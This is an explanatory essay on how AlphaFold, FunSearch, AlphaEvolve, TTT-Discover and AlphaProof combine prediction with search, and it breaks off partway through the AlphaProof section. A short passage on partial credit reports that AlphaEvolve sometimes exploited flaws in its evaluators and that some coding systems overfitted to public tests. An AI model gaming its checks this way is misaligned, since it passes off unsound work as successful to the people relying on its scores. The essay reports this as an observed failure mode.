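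AlphaFold 2 explicitly lowers a physical energy only in its last step, a short gradient descent on a conventional energy function. This step fixes unrealistic bond lengths and overlapping atoms, but Jumper and colleagues found that it does not improve accuracy by the usual measures. For a protein of 384 residues, one network takes about a minute on a single graphics processor, not counting the database search.

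At CASP14, the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median was 2.8 ångströms. David Baker's group ranked second overall, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that on the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on a standard 100-point accuracy scale, while the best models from other groups scored below 60.

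CASP14 had only 87 protein domains, so a larger test is better evidence of how well the predictions generalise. Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains whose structures became public after the training data cutoff, excluding any with a close relative whose structure was in the training set. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, so AlphaFold was not just copying the structures of close relatives.

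### How much search is left?

Running five networks and keeping the best output is a search in the strict sense, with a learned evaluator, but a very small one. In the simple model of search, five tries can make up for about 2.3 missing bits out of roughly 314.

The choice among the five candidates also matters little. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tests this on 100 proteins and complexes without close relatives in the training data. The candidate with AlphaFold 2's highest confidence score was the most accurate of the five at most 35% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. When it was not the most accurate, its TM-score, a measure of structural similarity from 0 to 1, was on average only 0.02 below the best candidate's. A version of AlphaFold 2 that produced a single structure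 would therefore usually be almost as good.

Recycling is harder to classify. It revises a candidate structure, but it runs for a set number of rounds and does not return to an earlier version if a change makes the structure worse, so it is closer to a long calculation than to trying hypotheses.

The network could still be searching implicitly. To look for this, Jumper and colleagues trained 48 extra structure modules, one for each Evoformer block, to convert the network's intermediate states into shapes. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the right shape appeared within the first few layers. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged whole sections many times and needed nearly its full depth. The researchers describe this as searching. But their method could show only one shape per block, so it can't distinguish a network that compares several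 alternatives from one that keeps revising a single guess. In most cases, the shape changed smoothly after the first few blocks, which fits revision somewhat better.

### With AlphaFold 3, sampling comes back

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how a diffusion model replaced the structure module. In training, the program adds random noise to the atom positions of known structures, and the network learns to recover the originals. To predict a new structure, the model starts from random positions and removes the noise in steps. Different random starts can lead to different structures, so the model produces a distribution of answers. The usual procedure is to run the model with five random seeds, draw five structures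 for each, and keep the highest-ranked of the 25.

For antibodies, 25 structures are too few. Antibodies are immune proteins that attach to a target, the antigen, and it is hard to predict where and how the two fit together. Abramson and colleagues used 1,000 seeds, or 5,000 structures, for their main antibody results. The top-ranked prediction kept improving up to 1,000 seeds. Drawing one structure per seed worked about as well as five, so the gain came from rerunning the whole network. In the simple model, 1,000 tries make up for about ten missing bits.

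Hitawala and Gray (2025), in *What does AlphaFold3 learn about antigen and nanobody docking*, found that AlphaFold 3 failed on 60% of antibodies and nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies) when run with a single seed. If every complex had the same 40% chance of success with each new seed, ten seeds would produce at least one correct structure 99.4% of the time, leaving little room for improvement. The steady improvement up to 1,000 seeds therefore suggests that the chance per seed is far lower for some complexes than for others. Ranking errors may also have contributed, since the evaluator is the model's own confidence score.

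Antibodies may need more sampling because an antibody and its target don't evolve together over millions of years, as two parts of one protein do, so there are no paired mutations to show where they touch. The network starts with less information, and sampling makes up some of the difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because drug molecules have no evolutionary record either, and AlphaFold 3 generally gains much less from extra seeds on them.

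Practice in 2026 follows the same pattern. Feldman and colleagues describe generating five candidates and ranking them by confidence as standard. Researchers generate more when they expect a structure to be hard to predict. In *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns*, which tests a newer structure predictor, the AlphaFold 3 comparison runs produced 50 structures for each protein-drug pair. *Combining AI Structure Prediction and Integrative Modeling for Nanobody-Antigen Complexes* starts from the finding that the top-ranked structure from an earlier version of AlphaFold was acceptable for only 25% of 40 complexes, and combines that version with other modelling methods.

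### Did evolution do the searching?

If AlphaFold 2 tests almost no shapes, its 314 bits must come from its weights and inputs. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) proposed that the evolutionary data in the alignment solve the global search problem by placing the prediction in roughly the right region. In this account, the network also holds an approximate energy function, which its later layers lower to reach a precise structure. "Energy" here means any score with its optimum near the true shape, and it need not match the physical free energy.

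To test this, they had to separate judging shapes from finding them. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence without any related sequences, and put a candidate structure, or decoy, in the template slot. They blanked out the decoy's own sequence and removed nearly all of its side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids, so that the network could not match the two sequences. Then they combined AlphaFold's confidence in its output with a measure of how closely the output resembled the decoy. If the network could only use evolutionary data, this score should have been nearly useless for judging decoys.

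AlphaFold could recognise good structures that it could not find itself. For 133 proteins with thousands of decoys (candidate structures) each, the ranking by AlphaFold's score had an average correlation of 0.925 with the ranking by true quality. The correlation was 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network trained specifically to judge structures, and 0.760 for Rosetta's energy function. But when AlphaFold had to predict the structures of these proteins without related sequences or a decoy, its average TM-score was only 0.408. A score below 0.5 usually means the overall fold is wrong.

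A second test makes it less likely that AlphaFold recognised the proteins from training. Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the ranking with models that other groups had submitted to CASP14, whose target structures were not public when AlphaFold's training data ended. AlphaFold beat every ranking method in the contest. The proteins could still have resembled older ones in general shape, so this doesn't show that the network worked purely from physics.

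The researchers then added an explicit search. They connected two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose structures and one to score them, and repeatedly adjusted the first copy's input to raise the second copy's confidence score. When neither method had evolutionary data, the search improved the TM-score over ordinary AlphaFold by more than 0.1 on 50 of 123 proteins. On others, the search ended in a poor local minimum. This is direct evidence that search can replace part of the information the alignment normally provides.

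In *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics*, Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani judged the hypothesis likely to be correct. Jumper and colleagues' results also fit it. They found that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but that going beyond about 100 adds little. When they removed two large databases, accuracy hardly changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points out of 100 for a few. This is what one would expect if the alignment mainly has to identify the right region, since extra sequences would add little once it has enough to do that.

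On this account, much of the search happened in nature. Each sequence in the alignment comes from an organism that survived with that version of the protein, and natural selection removed many of the versions that didn't work. Experimenters did more of the search when they measured the structures in the training set, and training took about eleven days on 128 specialised processors. AlphaFold reuses the results of evolution, experiment and training whenever someone submits a new sequence.

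### Physics or memory?

The main objection to Roney and Ovchinnikov is that AlphaFold may have memorized shapes from its training data and learned much less about energy than their test suggests. Some of the best evidence comes from fold-switching proteins, which adopt two quite different shapes, often depending on what they bind to. A system with a good energy function should be able to find both.

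Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated over 280,000 structures for 92 of these proteins, about 3,000 each. They used AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and two methods that vary the alignment to get more diverse results. They counted a protein as a success if at least one structure matched each of its two shapes, a generous standard much like pass@k with a $k$ in the thousands. They found both shapes for only 32 proteins, or 35%, although both were probably in the training data for nearly all 92.

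Seven more proteins had shapes that were not in the training data. AlphaFold generated about 280,000 more structures for these proteins and succeeded on only one protein, whose sequence was the closest to a known fold-switcher. One success in seven is weak evidence on its own. A system with a true success rate of 35% would succeed on at most one of seven about 23% of the time, and five of the seven proteins were relatives of the same bacterial protein, RfaH.

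An experiment on RfaH itself is more convincing. One end of this protein forms helices when the protein is inactive and flat sheets when it is active. That end also forms sheets when it is alone in solution. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of that end, with no related sequences and no recycling, and all 25 predictions had helices. Since the input contained no evolutionary evidence and the isolated end actually forms sheets, the helices almost certainly came from training on the complete protein.

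The researchers also repeated Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking test, using the two real shapes of each fold-switcher as the candidates. AlphaFold's score ranked the more stable shape higher half the time, no better than chance, and its ordinary confidence scores were misleading. One of the sampling methods did generate the less common shape for 18 proteins, but keeping only the predictions rated high-quality eliminated that shape for all but seven of them.

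This test is harder than the original because most of the decoys were wrong structures, while both shapes of a fold-switcher are real and presumably differ much less in energy. In *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, AlphaFold's scores correlated with how strongly various proteins bind to LC8, a protein with many partners. The paper concludes that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but one that probably resembles the natural one only near minima. This could reconcile the results, since such a function might separate a good structure from a slightly worse one nearby without helping to compare two distant minima.

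### Changing the protein

Feldman and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 200 proteins and complexes after replacing 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 70% of the residues. They chose replacements that should ruin the fold, such as a large water-loving residue in place of a small water-repelling one. With 40% of the residues replaced, the predicted structures of single chains still had the same overall fold on average. Average confidence fell below the usual threshold for a reliable prediction somewhere between 20% and 40% replacement. Most single chains also kept their predicted fold when 10% of the residues were deleted.

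"The same" means a TM-score of at least 0.5 against the original prediction, which allows for a lot of local change. Nobody made the mutated proteins in a laboratory, so some may keep their shape, though it is hard to believe that most do. The result also doesn't fit the simplest form of memorization, because proteins with close relatives in the training data behaved like proteins without them.

The alignment may partly explain why AlphaFold still predicts the old shape for a mutated protein. A protein that keeps 60% of its residues can still have recognisable relatives, and their paired mutations still indicate the old shape. Feldman and colleagues consider this possibility, and their comparison with ESMFold supports it. ESMFold predicts structures without an alignment, and its predictions changed sharply between 20% and 40% mutation. On Roney and Ovchinnikov's account, the evolutionary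 data would have led AlphaFold to the region of structures near the old shape, and its learned energy function would have been too weak to rule that region out.

AlphaFold can also overreact to small changes. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) searched 111 protein sequences from the COVID-19 virus and related sources for small changes that would mislead the system. Altering five residues was enough to produce a predicted structure far from the original by one common measure, with confidence about as high as before. That measure can be large when a single loose section moves out of place, so the structures may differ less than it suggests. Still, AlphaFold sometimes ignores 80 changes and sometimes overreacts to five, so it is not calculating energies accurately.

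*An Evaluation of Biomolecular Energetics Learned by AlphaFold* (2025) provides a more direct check by comparing the details of AlphaFold's structures with known physics. It covers more than 3.4 million interactions in 3,939 structures. AlphaFold 2 and 3 captured the basic energetic principles, but nearly a third of the contacts between side chains had the wrong partner. Repeated sampling from AlphaFold 3 also did not reproduce the range of shapes found in experiments.

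The best evidence that AlphaFold 2 has learned some physics comes from designed proteins. Their sequences come from a computer and have no natural relatives, yet AlphaFold 2 often predicts their shapes well from the sequence alone. Neither an alignment of related sequences nor a memorized structure of the same protein can explain this. However, designers tend to favour very stable, regular shapes, which makes these proteins easier to predict than most natural ones. Feldman and colleagues also point out that a significant share of the designs that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence fail in the laboratory.

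The evidence supports a role for both memory and physics. It is hard to explain the decoy tests unless AlphaFold has learned which structures are plausible, or the RfaH experiment unless it has also memorized shapes. The strong version of the energy hypothesis, in which AlphaFold could find any fold given the right evolutionary data, looks doubtful.

### One kind of question, answered very well

The failures share a source in AlphaFold's training. Jumper and colleagues describe the network as learning to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures that it trained on. Nearly all of these are structures of stable proteins, usually in one shape each, and a sequence that doesn't fold has no entry. AlphaFold receives natural proteins and mutants alike as strings of letters, but its training included the shapes of many natural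 proteins and almost no examples of whether a mutant still folds. Given the sequence of a protein that a mutation has ruined, it may therefore predict the shape of the intact one.

AlphaFold shows that a system can give superhuman answers to new questions with practically no search at the time of answering, provided that people have already solved many questions of the same kind and evolution has produced many related examples. No expert could work out the CASP14 structures to within an atom's width by looking at the sequences, and no program that searched for the structures could match that accuracy either. AlphaFold is much weaker evidence about kinds of question that have no archive of solved cases and nothing comparable to an evolutionary record.

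AlphaFold's confidence scores have the same limits. Across 10,795 recent protein chains, predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with real accuracy, so the scores are a useful guide for ordinary new proteins. For fold-switching proteins, however, the scores favoured structures that no experiment has found. A user with only AlphaFold's output could not have known which case applied without an experiment.

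## How does FunSearch find new mathematics by searching over programs?

Many mathematical questions ask for an object with certain properties, and a short program can check whether a given object has them. This makes their answers easier to check than a protein structure from AlphaFold, which requires an experiment. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, uses such a program as its evaluator. A language model writes small pieces of code, the evaluator scores what each piece produces, and the best pieces go back to the model as examples. FunSearch's best-known result concerns the cap set problem.

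### The cap set problem

A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line. In a three-by-three grid, for example, each point has two coordinates, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Lines wrap around, so a line that leaves the grid on the right comes back in on the left. The grid has twelve lines of three points: three rows, three columns and six diagonals, four of which wrap.

The four corners form a cap set, and no cap set on this grid has five points. A cap set has at most two points in each row, so five points would have to be split two, two and one, with one point, P, alone in its row. Three other lines pass through P, and the remaining four points all lie on them, so one of those lines contains two of the four. Those two points and P make three in a line, which a cap set cannot contain.

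The same question can be asked with more coordinates. In dimension 8 there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points, and *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) puts the size of the search space at around $3^{1600}$, a number with more than 760 digits. The exact maximum size of a cap set is known only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in dimension 8 had 496 points.

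Mathematicians care even more about how fast the maximum grows. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in dimension $n$, the capacity is

$$C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}.$$

$C$ is at least 2 because the $2^n$ points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 always form a cap set, and it is at most 3 because there are only $3^n$ points in total. Before FunSearch, the best lower and upper bounds were 2.2180 and 2.756.

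### How the loop works

FunSearch uses the language model to rewrite one function in a program that builds a cap set, rather than to produce the cap set directly. The researchers wrote most of the program, and this fixed part is called the skeleton. The skeleton uses the function to compute a priority for every point, then goes through the points from highest to lowest priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line.

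The first version of that function returns zero for every point, so the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order. Any point that contains a 2 lies on a line with two earlier points, one with every 2 changed to 0 and one with every 2 changed to 1. The program therefore selects exactly the points that contain no 2. In dimension 8 there are $2^8 = 256$ of them, about half the old record.

FunSearch then repeats these steps:

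1. It chooses one of several islands, which are separate populations of programs, and picks two programs from it, favouring those that are short and score well.
2. It builds a prompt with the two functions in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, followed by the heading of an empty version 2.
3. The language model fills in version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It rejects programs that crash, run for too long or produce something invalid.
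5. If the new program is valid, it joins the same island.

Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the best program on a surviving island. Keeping the islands apart makes the search less likely to get stuck on variations of one mediocre idea. The language model, Google's code-writing model Codey, keeps the same weights throughout, so everything FunSearch learns about the problem is in its collection of programs.

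### What it found

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, but only 4 of 140 runs (1 in 35) found one that large. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their results took around a million programs.

To raise the lower bound on the capacity, the researchers used FunSearch to look for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. One of the recipes it found raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated its twelve coordinates as four groups of three and that the recipe had a symmetry within each group. They then searched only for recipes with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller space that let them work in higher dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The upper bound is still 2.756. FunSearch cannot lower it, because that would take a proof that no larger sets exist.

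The symmetry also suggests that searching over programs supplied some of the missing information. Fewer than 1% of full recipes of this size are symmetric, yet three of five runs found a full recipe without being told to look for symmetry, and all three recipes were symmetric. If the runs had picked full recipes at random, the chance of all three being symmetric would have been below one in a million. Searching over programs therefore acts as a strong prior toward regular objects, which often have short programs even when they are huge. For example, the recipe behind the 2.2202 bound has 237,984 vectors, but the function that generates it takes only a few lines.

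Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain this as a loose preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, points out that this isn't quite right, because a program of about 40 lines could find the true maximum in any dimension by trying every possible set but would practically never finish. FunSearch throws out slow programs, so its preference is closer to the one in Levin's universal search, which counts running time as well as length.

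FunSearch also found a program for packing items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible, placing each item before seeing the next. Once found, the program can pack new lists without further search, which makes it a form of amortized prediction that uses a few lines of code instead of a trained network. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rule does this only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leaves a larger gap, which a later item is more likely to fill. The researchers evolved the rule on lists of 5,000 items. On lists of 100,000, it used only 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

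### Which parts matter?

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* tests FunSearch with parts removed or replaced. The task was to find a complete symmetric recipe of 3,003 vectors. Each version had five runs, most with about 2.5 million programs.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One example program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
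| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (always the first prompt) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutations instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

These counts are too small to prove much. If two of ten runs succeed, both successes will fall in a given group of five 22% of the time by chance. The average scores are more informative, and they dropped most without evolution and without the skeleton. StarCoder did only slightly worse than Codey, and its sets were still large enough to beat the old bound on the capacity.

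Replacing the language model with random changes made a much clearer difference. The researchers designed these mutations by hand and tuned them so that they could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 vectors of the complete set. Davis obtained the figures for FunSearch's best run from one of the system's developers. The first program was 1,161 vectors short. After 840 calls to the language model, the gap was 468, and after 88,548 it was 75. Closing that last gap took another 1.6 million calls. The language model was therefore a far better source of candidates than random editing, but finding the complete set still took a very large search.

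The same supplement compares FunSearch with a conventional solver. The researchers split each problem into 1,024 parts and ran the solver on every part for at least 50 hours. It completed only the smallest of the five recipes, while FunSearch completed four. The solver completed three when given extra constraints that earlier mathematicians had derived by hand, and FunSearch completed all five once it could use the symmetry. This second comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers report no run in which the solver could also use the symmetry. A FunSearch experiment of two million programs would cost about $800 to $1,400.

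### Davis's objection

Davis thought the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. His main complaint was that the language model plays such a shallow part. By his account, it is given two functions and writes a third, about a million times, without being told what the problem is or that a greedy program will use its function. He argued that an AI of superhuman mathematical ability would have no opportunity to use that ability in the same role. He judged FunSearch "one of the most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics, and he saw essentially no reason to expect it or any related technique to help with pressing scientific and engineering problems.

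Davis was right about most of this, but he overlooked that the model could see the name of the cap set problem. The function that the researchers supplied for rewriting has a one-line description, which calls its output the priority for adding a point to the cap set. The prompt does leave out the greedy program and the evaluator, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves say that the model uses little context about the problem and is best seen as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. They also chose a fast model over a better one.

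His forecast did badly, largely because DeepMind changed the feature he criticised. AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, gives the language model a description of the problem, advice from the user and detailed feedback on earlier attempts. It can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It needs thousands of samples instead of millions, and unlike FunSearch it benefits from stronger models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to an engineering problem, improving code for computing on encrypted data.

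In the simple model of search, a thousandfold drop in samples corresponds to about ten bits. Much of the search now happens inside the programs AlphaEvolve writes, so this drop doesn't mean that it searches a thousand times less.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several cases, and fell short on others. According to the paper, experts could probably have found some of the improvements using conventional numerical methods. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

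For most of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a construction. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and was scored on the result. One call to the language model could thus start a search through millions of candidates. Programs that explored widely tended to do well early on, and those that made fine adjustments did well later.

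In its other mode, AlphaEvolve looked for a single program that works for every size of a problem. This is harder, but it produced some of the results the team found most exciting. For one problem, about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

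A related problem shows how much a hint can help. A Nikodym set is a kind of subset of a finite grid with $q$ points along each side, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. For certain values of $q$, mathematicians already had two-dimensional sets of size about $q^2 - q^{3/2}$. Without hints, AlphaEvolve only found sets smaller than the full grid by an amount on the order of $q \log q$, which is a much smaller saving when $q$ is large. The team then repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that a saving of $q^{3/2}$ was possible, but not how to achieve it. It immediately found sets with a saving of that order, and eventually matched the known result. In Gowers's terms, this was a short hint that saved a great deal of search, but nobody could have given it with confidence for an open question.

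AlphaEvolve did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Some projects therefore need much more human work than the few hours of setup that Georgiev and colleagues report.

The choice of language model mattered less on easy problems than on hard ones. On an inequality the team used for testing, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but each call cost so much less that it could beat the published bound for a few dollars. On the Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source successor, reports a similar tradeoff on packing 32 circles into a square. Three larger models beat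 AlphaEvolve's originally reported result within the normal budget, while a small open model needed 50 extra rounds.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had had time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool when progress requires a deep new idea.

### Is evolution better than sampling again and again?

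FunSearch did much worse without evolution, but its language model had little information besides the earlier programs. A model that can read a description of the problem might do well by writing many programs from scratch and keeping the best.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, with two simple methods, each given $20 per problem. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A version that also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring the best ones, did so on six. Because of the expense, they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change.

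How the researchers posed a problem mattered more than which method they used. For one inequality, the best bound in the literature was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. This further improvement was roughly twenty times as large as the one from searching the original space. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve reached a known result on circle packing in three runs out of three with the advice, but in only one without it.

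A comparison with a much larger budget had mixed results. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) gave plain sampling and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, 25,600 attempts each with the same open model. One of the three problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the goal is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that no single difference between a number in the first group and one in the second appears too often. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, but with {1, 4} and {2, 3} no difference appears more than once. The open question is how low the highest count can be, as a share of $n$, when $n$ is large. The other two problems concern functions combined with shifted copies of themselves.

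| Method | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, later version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| Plain sampling, 25,600 attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve, 25,600 attempts | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
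| TTT-Discover, 25,600 attempts | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

Plain sampling beat OpenEvolve on the Erdős problem, and even AlphaEvolve, which used different models. OpenEvolve did better on the other two problems, even though its prompts grew so long that many of the model's answers were cut off.

Evolution clearly helped in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which compares it with plain prompting on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each run used 64 proposals from the same small model. Plain prompting gained little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept improving.

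The difference probably depends on how likely the model is to write a good program in one attempt. If that is fairly likely, sampling will find one and evolution adds little. If a good program requires many improvements that build on each other, a single sample written from scratch has to contain them all.

Evolutionary search can also waste much of its computation. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems and found that about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. They also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical constants with a standard optimizer, using only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of the 15 cases compared, this matched or beat the final result of the whole run, so the later rounds on these problems were mostly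 an inefficient way to adjust constants.

A language model is also not always the best source of changes. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), a search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors, a genetic algorithm without a language model scored 47% higher than the language model's search and used about a fifteenth as many evaluations. But this score measured how much information the codes can hold, and the genetic algorithm received no feedback on how many errors they can correct. It also used the same representation of codes as the language model, so the choice of search space may again explain much of the result.

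None of these results favours prediction without search. Plain sampling is still explicit hypothesis search, and many of the sampled programs run searches of their own.

### Training on the problem itself

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve never change the weights of their language models. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, TTT-Discover, keeps training the model on its own attempts at a single problem. It runs 50 rounds of 512 attempts, which costs about $500.

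Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which is the wrong aim when one only needs a single excellent answer. TTT-Discover instead maximizes

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is the score of an attempt and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the best attempts. Suppose one model always scores 0.9, while another scores 1.0 a tenth of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The first has the better average, 0.9 against 0.55. With $\beta = 50$, however, the formula gives the first model 45 and the second about 47.7, so training favours the model that is occasionally excellent.

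With the same number of attempts, TTT-Discover beat both plain sampling and OpenEvolve on all three mathematical problems. It set new records on two and fell just short of AlphaEvolve on the third. The gap was much larger in a programming contest to speed up a calculation that AlphaFold uses. On one type of graphics processor, TTT-Discover's program took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 plain samples. This result is hard to reconcile with Davis's prediction that related techniques would be of no use in engineering. In a second contest, though, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry.

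Stored programs are still needed when the model is trained. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to pack 26 circles into a square, where the record for the sum of the radii is about 2.636. After 200 rounds, the average best score was 2.35 with training and 2.03 without it, and tripling the number of rounds without training raised that only to 2.10. But when every attempt had to start from the original program, the trained model did worse than an untrained model that evolved stored programs. It almost never wrote an advanced program in a single step, so it had few successes to learn from.

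The trained model also did better on problems it had not trained on, so it had learned something about improving programs in general. But longer training does not always help. On a different set of graphics-processor tasks, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) finds that performance peaks after one or two training steps and then declines. The study used only 320 attempts, and it suggests that long training helps mainly when good scores are rare.

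### Why partial credit matters

All these systems need an evaluator that is fast and gives partial credit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best with such an evaluator and a skeleton that isolates the part to evolve. AlphaEvolve, however, can work without a narrow skeleton, and it can spend hours on an evaluation if enough machines run in parallel.

Partial credit is harder to do without, because it lets the search find an answer in stages. In FunSearch's best run on the recipe of 3,003 vectors, an evaluator that checked only whether the recipe was complete would have given every program the same score for more than 1.7 million calls, so evolution would have had no basis for selecting among them.

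The user can sometimes create partial credit by changing the score. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, because it also improves when two cylinders move closer without touching.

A graded score can also mislead the search. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited faults in its evaluators, for example when an evaluator tested a function at only certain points to check that it was positive everywhere. Pelleriti and colleagues found a milder form of this on programming-contest problems. When they rescored programs on hidden tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems.

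Proofs are the most important case that FunSearch does not cover. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving because they saw no clear way to give a detailed enough score to proofs that don't yet work.

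## What do tree search and test-time training add to AlphaProof?

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, scores unfinished proofs with a trained network that estimates how far each one is from completion. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network also suggests steps, a tree search explores them, and Lean checks each one. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also retrains itself on variations of the problem it is trying to solve.

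### A proof as a game

People usually build Lean proofs from tactics, small programs that each carry out a step of reasoning. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" starts with no assumptions and one goal, the whole statement. The tactic `intro h` turns "P and Q" into an assumption called h and leaves "Q and P" as the goal. The tactic `constructor` splits that goal into two, Q and P. Then `exact h.2` proves Q from the second half of h, and `exact h.1` proves P from the first half. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

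After every tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the available assumptions and the remaining goals. A proof state is like a position in a game because it contains everything a player needs to continue. The tactics are the moves, and Lean applies the rules exactly and rejects illegal moves. There is no opponent, and the program can go back to any earlier state. Unlike a chess program, AlphaProof therefore never has to commit to a move, and it keeps a single tree for the whole attempt.

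Searching for a proof in Lean is in some ways harder than playing chess. A typical chess position has about thirty legal moves, but a tactic is a line of text that can refer to any theorem in Lean's library, so there are practically unlimited possible tactics. Unlike a chess game, a failed proof attempt also runs out of time without a result, so it remains unclear whether the statement is false or the search was too short.

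AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it applies, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. If one subgoal needs three more tactics and the other needs eight, the value is −8, not −11. This encourages the network to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

Splitting a goal can also save a great deal of search, because Lean can check each part separately. AlphaProof can keep its proof of one subgoal whatever happens with the others. But the full proof requires proving every subgoal, so a split that produces even one false subgoal is useless.

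### Six suggestions at a time

The network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Given a proof state, it generates six tactics and estimates the state's value.

Each round of the search, called a simulation, starts from the original statement and follows the tree down to an unexplored state. The network suggests tactics there, Lean tries them, and the program discards the invalid ones and merges any that lead to the same state. The program then uses the network's estimate for the new state to update the values of the states above it. On the way down, at each state $s$, it chooses the tactic $a$ with the highest

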